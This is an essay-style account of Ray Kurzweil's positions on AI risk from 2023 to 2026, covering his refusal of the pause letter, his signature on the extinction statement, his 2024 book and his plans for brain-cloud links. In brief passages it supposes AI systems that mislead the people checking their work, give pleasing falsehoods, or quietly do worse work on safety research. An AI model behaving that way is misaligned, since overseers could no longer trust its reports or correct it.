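The third objection fits the letter least well. The signers wrote that they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general". They wanted developers to step back from the race to ever larger models and make existing systems more accurate, safe and interpretable. A hospital could have kept using AI to read scans, and a chemist could have trained a small model to search for battery materials. Kurzweil lists the fields that benefit from AI but does not say how much of the work in them needed a model larger than GPT-4.

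His case was stronger for general-purpose models, because one such model can help in many fields at once and delaying it holds all of them back. AI systems have since produced important research results, including in mathematics. For someone who accepts the law of accelerating returns, a delay also pushes back every later advance that depends on the delayed one.

Even so, a six-month pause would only have postponed most of these benefits. The real loss would have been the people who died in the meantime. About 60 million people die each year. If the pause had delayed by six months a technology able to prevent one death in ten, an assumption generous to Kurzweil, about 3 million more people would have died, or roughly 0.04 percent of the world's 8 billion. Counting only people now alive, the pause would have saved more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction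 by more than 0.04 percentage points. Nobody knows whether it would have done so. Six months might have produced useful safety rules, or it might only have let the slower companies catch up. Kurzweil did not estimate the deaths a pause would cause or how much it would reduce the risk of extinction.

He wrote that he preferred to address the signers' concerns "in a more tailored way", but he did not name any specific measures. This was a return to his idea of fine-grained relinquishment, without the detail he had given for nanotechnology and the 1918 flu genome. The letter proposed several tailored measures, such as tracking large pools of computing power, making developers liable for harm, and funding technical safety research. Kurzweil could have backed any of these while rejecting the pause.

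Both sides also appealed to the Asilomar AI Principles. The signers quoted the principle that people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources" and complained that this was not happening. Kurzweil cited his part in the 2017 conference as evidence that he knew safety was "a critical issue". He did not dispute the signers' complaint. He also did not discuss loss of control, one of their main fears, although he had said in 2017 that intelligence was inherently uncontrollable.

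### His name on the extinction statement

On May 30, 2023, three weeks after Kurzweil's press release, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023).

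Kurzweil also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. An October 2024 copy lists him under other notable figures as "Principal Researcher and AI Visionary, Google". John-Clark Levin, research lead at Kurzweil AI, is listed among the AI scientists. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that the organisation verified signatories by e-mail or personal contact. The online form for new signers also sent them an e-mail to confirm their identity, so a forged signature is unlikely.

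Kurzweil probably signed after the first day. A copy of the Center for AI Safety's online list from May 31, 2023, shows neither him nor Levin. That copy ends with a button for showing more names, but the order of the names suggests that his was not among the hidden ones. In October 2024 he appeared well up the list, just before the computer scientist Frank Hutter. The earlier copy shows Hutter and the people around him, but not Kurzweil. Bill Gates also appears near the top of the later list and is missing from that part of the earlier one, so the organisation seems to have inserted prominent people as they joined. The press release does not mention Kurzweil either. The exact date of his signature is unknown, and he does not appear to have explained publicly why he signed.

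Kurzweil's name does not appear in a January 2026 copy of the Center for AI Safety page, but this is no sign that he withdrew. The copy shows only about fifty names, most likely the part of the list that the page displays first, and hundreds of others are missing too, including Kaplan and Yudkowsky. A June 2024 printout also stops after about fifty names, and a copy from four months later includes him.

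### Ranking a risk and choosing a remedy

Kurzweil could sign the extinction statement and refuse the pause letter without contradicting himself, because the statement ranks a risk and the letter prescribes a remedy. A person can think AI might cause human extinction and still think a six-month pause is unworkable or would do more harm than good. Kurzweil had likewise shared Joy's fears but disagreed with his remedy.

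The Center for AI Safety wrote its statement for people who disagreed in this way. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message". He hoped to unite experts who shared a general concern but differed about the particular risks and what to do about them. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the statement but not the pause letter. Musk and Wozniak signed only the pause letter, and Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that they were missing from the new list. Bengio and Russell signed both.

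The statement could attract so many people partly because it committed them to so little. It gives no probability of extinction, no date and no account of how extinction might happen, and it includes no call for anyone to stop doing anything. An executive could sign it and still approve larger training runs. Some newspapers suspected that the companies were seeking publicity or favourable regulation. Hendrycks saw more value in the statement because several industry leaders had previously voiced their fears only in private, and he called it a "coming-out" for them.

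Kurzweil had already discussed the risk in public for years when he signed the extinction statement. In TIME he had compared AI with older dangers to reassure his readers, whereas the statement uses nearly the same comparison to argue that AI deserves as much attention as pandemics and nuclear war. Governments have answered the nuclear danger with treaties and inspections, so someone who gives AI the same priority has reason to consider burdensome measures for it too. Signing did not oblige Kurzweil to support a pause, but it made his silence about the "more tailored" alternative harder to justify.

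Kurzweil may have had an interest in the outcome because he worked for Google, which was competing with OpenAI and would have had to observe the pause. The extinction statement required nothing of Google. Koetsier also gave Kurzweil's role at Singularity Group, which promotes the idea of accelerating technological progress, as a reason to expect his refusal. Neither connection shows why he refused, and he had made the same economic argument against Joy in 2000, before he worked for Google.

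The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 also ranked the danger, but proposed a much stronger remedy than the pause letter. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that people could develop it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Turning Point USA, a conservative organisation, reported more than 29,000 signatures soon after its release, including those of Wozniak, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of AI. It is unclear whether Kurzweil signed. His objection about vagueness would apply to this statement too, since somebody would have to decide when a system counts as superintelligent and how much agreement makes a consensus. His objection about lost research would be weaker against it than against the pause letter, because developers could still build any system below superintelligence.

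## Merging with AI as his answer to the danger, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024, about a year after the extinction statement, Kurzweil published *The Singularity is Nearer: When We Merge with AI*, a sequel to his 2005 book. He argues that AI will become part of people, so they will not end up competing with it. If people can meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges, he writes, they will transform life for the better by 2045. He then adds, "Yet if we fail, our very survival is in question."

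Nathaniel Rich quoted only the hopeful half of that passage in a New York Times review, which apicciano reprinted in *New Book*. Rich objected that the "if" covers nearly everything that matters, and thought that such extreme optimism becomes fatalism. Leaving out the sentence about survival makes Kurzweil look more complacent than he is. But Rich's objection still holds, because the reassurance means little unless Kurzweil can explain how people will meet the challenges.

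### Concessions in TIME

In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an essay drawn from the book and published by TIME on June 25, Kurzweil (2024) concedes more than he did in his 2014 article. He begins with a 2023 US declaration that urged states to keep human control over nuclear weapons, and he calls human control "hazier than it might seem". If commanders authorise an AI system to stop an incoming nuclear attack, they have to decide how much freedom to give it, and a system general enough to stop an attack could also help to carry one out. A reviewer for the Cato Institute complained in 2025 that the book presents AI as a way to make nuclear command systems less likely to malfunction, without asking whether AI might itself start a nuclear war. Kurzweil comes closer to that danger in the essay, but he leaves open how much freedom such a system should have.

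He also writes that people will not be able to fully understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions, however well it explains them. He compares them to the world's best Go player listening to a far stronger program explain its strategy. This comparison understates the human disadvantage. A Go player who cannot follow the program's reasoning can still count the score at the end, whereas people who took an AI's advice about an epidemic or a financial system might not recognise a bad result until it was too late to reverse.

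Kurzweil expects military powers to race for superintelligence because it could decide a war and would bring great economic benefits. He writes that a race "increases the chances that safety precautions around AI alignment could be neglected". Yet in the same essay he asks whether anyone would want their own side to obey a ban on autonomous weapons that an enemy ignored, and suggests they would want a more intelligent weapon instead. If every government reasons this way, the result is the race he warns about. He had reasoned the same way about the pause letter.

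According to the Cato Institute review, Kurzweil divides the risks from superintelligent AI into misuse, outer misalignment and inner misalignment in the book's chapter on peril. Misuse means the AI carries out its operators' harmful intentions. His example in TIME is a drone that takes medicine to a hospital in the rainy season and could later carry a bomb there. Outer misalignment means programmers with good aims give the AI instructions that do not match those aims. For instance, a company that wants satisfied customers might reward a model for closing complaints. Inner misalignment means the AI learns undesirable ways of reaching its goal, such as misleading the people who check its work.

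### Grounds for hope

For misalignment, Kurzweil points to research on "eliciting latent knowledge", which is meant to make an AI report everything relevant it knows instead of what it expects people to want to hear. When an AI is trained on human approval and people cannot check its answer, a pleasing falsehood can earn as much reward as the truth. Kurzweil calls the research promising but does not claim that it has succeeded. In 2005, by contrast, he had seen no workable technical strategy against a hostile AI. If the research succeeded, it would weaken his point about Go, because a person who could not follow an AI's whole plan could still act on an honest answer to a simple question, such as whether the plan would stop people from switching the AI off.

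Kurzweil repeats his argument from 2005 that a free market will keep AI beneficial, because customers have to accept each step towards superintelligence. The argument works best for faults that customers can see and care about. It applies poorly to the military buyers in the arms race he describes, who may accept a dangerous system because it is more likely to win.

Kurzweil also writes that AI will reflect human values "because in an important sense it will be us". The phrase comes from his 2005 book, where he was writing about AI inside people's bodies and brains. In TIME he argues instead from AI's origin in "a deeply integrated economic infrastructure", which is a much weaker connection. Suppose a company found that its model, without disclosing it, did worse work on safety research than on similar tasks of other kinds. People would have built that model, and the company would have had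 every commercial reason to make it useful. Doing unwelcome work badly and keeping quiet about it may be a human trait, but sharing that trait would not make AI safer, and customers could easily miss the fault.

Finally, Kurzweil compares AI with nuclear war, which most people around him thought almost inevitable when he was a child. He takes its avoidance as proof that humanity can use dangerous technology responsibly. He must mean restraint since the United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945. That restraint is encouraging, but governments lost no income by leaving their warheads unused, whereas companies earn money from AI only by running it. According to the Cato Institute review, there are about 9,440 active warheads, down from 64,449 in 1986. Treaties caused much of that reduction, and Kurzweil is more open to public rules in this essay than he was in 2014. He welcomes the EU AI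 Act and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries pledged to prioritize safe AI development, and says much will depend on how quickly policymakers learn from early mistakes.

### From the phone to the cloud

Unlike these arguments, Kurzweil's more distinctive answer requires people to merge with machines. He thinks human minds are already starting to do so (Jefferson Public Radio, 2025). In *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of transcripts of his talks and interviews, he gives his usual example, the smartphone. He says it already extends the mind, but slowly, since looking something up takes five to twenty seconds, while a memory simply appears.

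Kurzweil expects to remove that delay in the 2030s with tiny robots that would travel through the capillaries to the brain and connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. Higher levels of the neocortex deal with more abstract ideas, and the cloud would add levels of artificial neurons above them. He expects a large gain because neurons operate at several hundred cycles per second and digital computers at several billion, a ratio of roughly ten million.

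Kurzweil writes that by the time the connection works, the nonbiological part of the mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. Because the biological part will stay the same while the rest grows exponentially, he expects thought to be largely nonbiological by the late 2030s and the gain to be at least a millionfold by 2045. By his own figure, computing power per dollar doubles about every sixteen months. At that rate, going from a thousandfold to a millionfold takes ten doublings, or a little over thirteen years. His timeline therefore requires a thousandfold gain by about 2032, or help from better software, which he also expects.

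Kurzweil thinks that once people and AI form one mind, there will no longer be two sides to fight. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* describes his whole career as an attempt to correct the way films portray AI as an outside threat. Merging would also fill a gap in his earlier reasoning. In 2006 he could name nothing that would protect people from an AI smarter than they were, but people who had merged with AI might be intelligent enough to protect themselves.

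Even if people merged with AI, companies and governments could still run AI systems with no person attached. On Kurzweil's figures, a link that expanded a mind's capacity a thousandfold would leave biology supplying about 0.1 percent of the total, so a separate system using the same computers would lose almost nothing by doing without a brain. Merged people would have a much better chance of keeping up with such a system than unmerged people, but they would still need it to be aligned. Merging also doesn't prevent misuse. A terrorist could have a link too, and Kurzweil writes that these methods will enhance intelligence "regardless of our values".

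### The years before the link

Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and the link between brains and AI some time in the 2030s. In between, people with ordinary brains would have to manage machines that match or exceed them. TWiT's *Beyond AGI* reports from a 2025 interview that by human-level he means AI that can do what an expert in every field can do, all at once. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every sixteen months, the price of a human-level machine in 2029 would buy nearly five times as much computing in 2032 and about 180 times as much in 2039. If software improved at the same rate, those figures would rise to about 23 and 33,000. More computing does not translate directly into more intelligence, but Kurzweil's forecasts depend on a close connection between them.

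Kurzweil also writes that engineers will create the brain interfaces "aided by superhuman AI". They would have to trust that AI with the design of a device that goes into people's brains before anyone had merged with it. They could not rely on the merger to make the AI trustworthy, so they would have to align it first.

In an October 2024 interview, one of the transcripts in *Ray Kurzweil*, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked why the Singularity should take until 2045 if AI reaches human level by 2029 and keeps doubling in power. Kurzweil agreed that AI would go beyond human abilities in the 2030s, but said the Singularity depends on people expanding their own intelligence. Diamandis then asked whether self-improving AI would cause a sudden takeoff. "No, but it's going to be exponential," Kurzweil said. He rejected the idea of an AI that brings about the Singularity in a fraction of a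 second, though he added that exponential growth keeps getting faster and so can seem similar.

Gradual growth would let people study the failures of weaker systems and correct them before building stronger ones, which would partly answer the warning that they will get only one chance. But machines could still gradually overtake people before the merger. Steady growth in computing also does not guarantee steady growth in what AI can do. In the book, Kurzweil describes recent breakthroughs that seemed to come "without much warning that a leap forward is imminent". In his example, the MIT scientist Tomaso Poggio thought in October 2014 that machines were at least two decades from describing the content of an image. The next month, Google demonstrated a system that could do it.

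Kurzweil's other reply is that defences will improve too. Diamandis asked him about a 20 percent chance of a bad outcome, a figure Diamandis attributed to Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton. Kurzweil neither accepted nor disputed the number. He said that fire both cooks food and burns people, and that critics imagine future problems while assuming that people will have only today's tools. That is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes defences won't improve. But many of the new tools developed before the link would themselves be powerful AI systems, and people would need a way to tell whether those were aligned.

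In Barcelona in March 2025, a moderator asked Kurzweil why he was so sure that superintelligence would not turn hostile. "I am not totally optimistic," he answered, and said that superpowers might use AI to control people. Asked directly whether people would lose control of AI, he said that online information was becoming more positive and that more powerful methods arrive along with new problems. Earlier in the talk, he had cited the decline of hallucinations, or false statements by language models, as evidence that people are handling the risks. This decline is poor evidence about control, because it shows that models are becoming more accurate but not what they will do with accurate knowledge.

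He was more direct in the TWiT interview that year, calling the threats from AI "real and serious". He denied that they amount to an alien invasion from Mars, since people make AI, and said that people must train it to mirror human reasoning. This is a demand for alignment, but a model that reasoned like a person could still have a bad person's aims. He also called for advancing the ethical ideals that AI reflects, which addresses that problem but is much harder to turn into a training method.

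### What exists of the link

The length of the dangerous period depends on how soon the brain link arrives. Kurzweil supports his dates by citing his record. He told TWiT that 86 percent of his 147 predictions for 2009 had come true within a year of the date. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates of his accuracy are much lower. Even a good record of predictions about computers would be limited evidence about the link, because it has to pass medical trials and people have to agree to use it.

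In September 2026 Kurzweil became a product and vision advisor to Subsense, a company in Palo Alto, California, that wants to link brains to computers without surgery. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, explains that a user would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, like an allergy spray. Once the particles reached the brain, magnetic coils in a cap or headset would control them to stimulate neurons in a chosen area or read the neurons' activity. The plan resembles one that Kurzweil described in 2003, when he called nanobots a significant improvement on surgical implants.

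Subsense has not shown that the method works in people. The company had raised $27 million and was running experiments on mice. The cap it displayed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up. Subsense (2026) described itself as preclinical, meaning it had not begun human trials. It hopes to start with medical uses and sell to consumers later. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, is further along with its surgical implants. According to Oreskovic, it has put chips in the brains of roughly a dozen people, and paralysed patients have used them to control computers by thought.

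Even if either product succeeded, it would fall far short of what Kurzweil forecasts. A computer can move a cursor by reading a person's intention, but to add new levels of abstract thought it would have to exchange ideas with the neocortex in both directions, quickly enough that they felt like the person's own. Subsense has not yet shown that this is possible. The company could still make rapid progress, and Kurzweil's timetable leaves most of the 2030s for it, but each year of delay would lengthen the period in which people face stronger machines unaided.

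### Who would be deciding

A working link would create a different risk by making the AI's bad advice harder to recognise. Kurzweil said in Barcelona that people will not know whether an answer came from their biological brain or from its AI extension, which he counts as a benefit. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot can compare it with their own judgement. If the AI part of a merged mind were misaligned, its suggestions would seem like the person's own thoughts, and the person might rely on the same faulty AI to check them. Whoever ran the computers in the cloud could also change how users think.

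Kurzweil raises part of this problem himself in TIME. He asks where human decisions will be made once people's thoughts are largely nonbiological, but does not answer. He concludes that people should stop relying on an unstable distinction between humans and AI and concentrate on making AI safe and aligned. In the essay, then, merging makes human control harder to define, while in his interviews he treats it as a reason not to worry about losing control. Merging could also complete the growing dependence that Kaczynski described, because a person who did nearly all their thinking in the cloud could not disconnect without losing most of their mind.

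Some people will refuse to merge with AI. Diamandis told Kurzweil that about 20 percent of his audiences say yes when he asks who would like to connect their brain to the cloud, and he suggested that humanity might split into separate species. Kurzweil replied that people once doubted they would carry a phone every day, and now nearly everyone does. He may be right about demand, but a phone user can leave the device at home, while a person who refuses a link that makes others vastly more intelligent could be at their mercy, and the contest would then be between merged and unmerged people.

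The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that people who merge with AI would survive as themselves. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), published that November, sets her view beside Kurzweil's. She argues that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you", and that people who enhance themselves may end their lives without knowing it. Kurzweil told the magazine that people created AI and that it is a way of "expanding who we are", because humans are defined by expanding how they think. His answer is about humanity as a whole and doesn't address Schneider's question of whether a particular person would still exist afterwards.

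Schneider's objection depends on what makes someone the same person over time, which philosophers have not settled. Kurzweil describes himself as an information pattern, and people do survive great changes between childhood and old age. But a child's brain does not end up as only a thousandth of the adult's mind. If Schneider is right, people who merged would still be replaced by AI, though gradually and voluntarily. Asking the first merged people whether they had survived would not settle the matter, because a successor with all of someone's memories would also report having survived.
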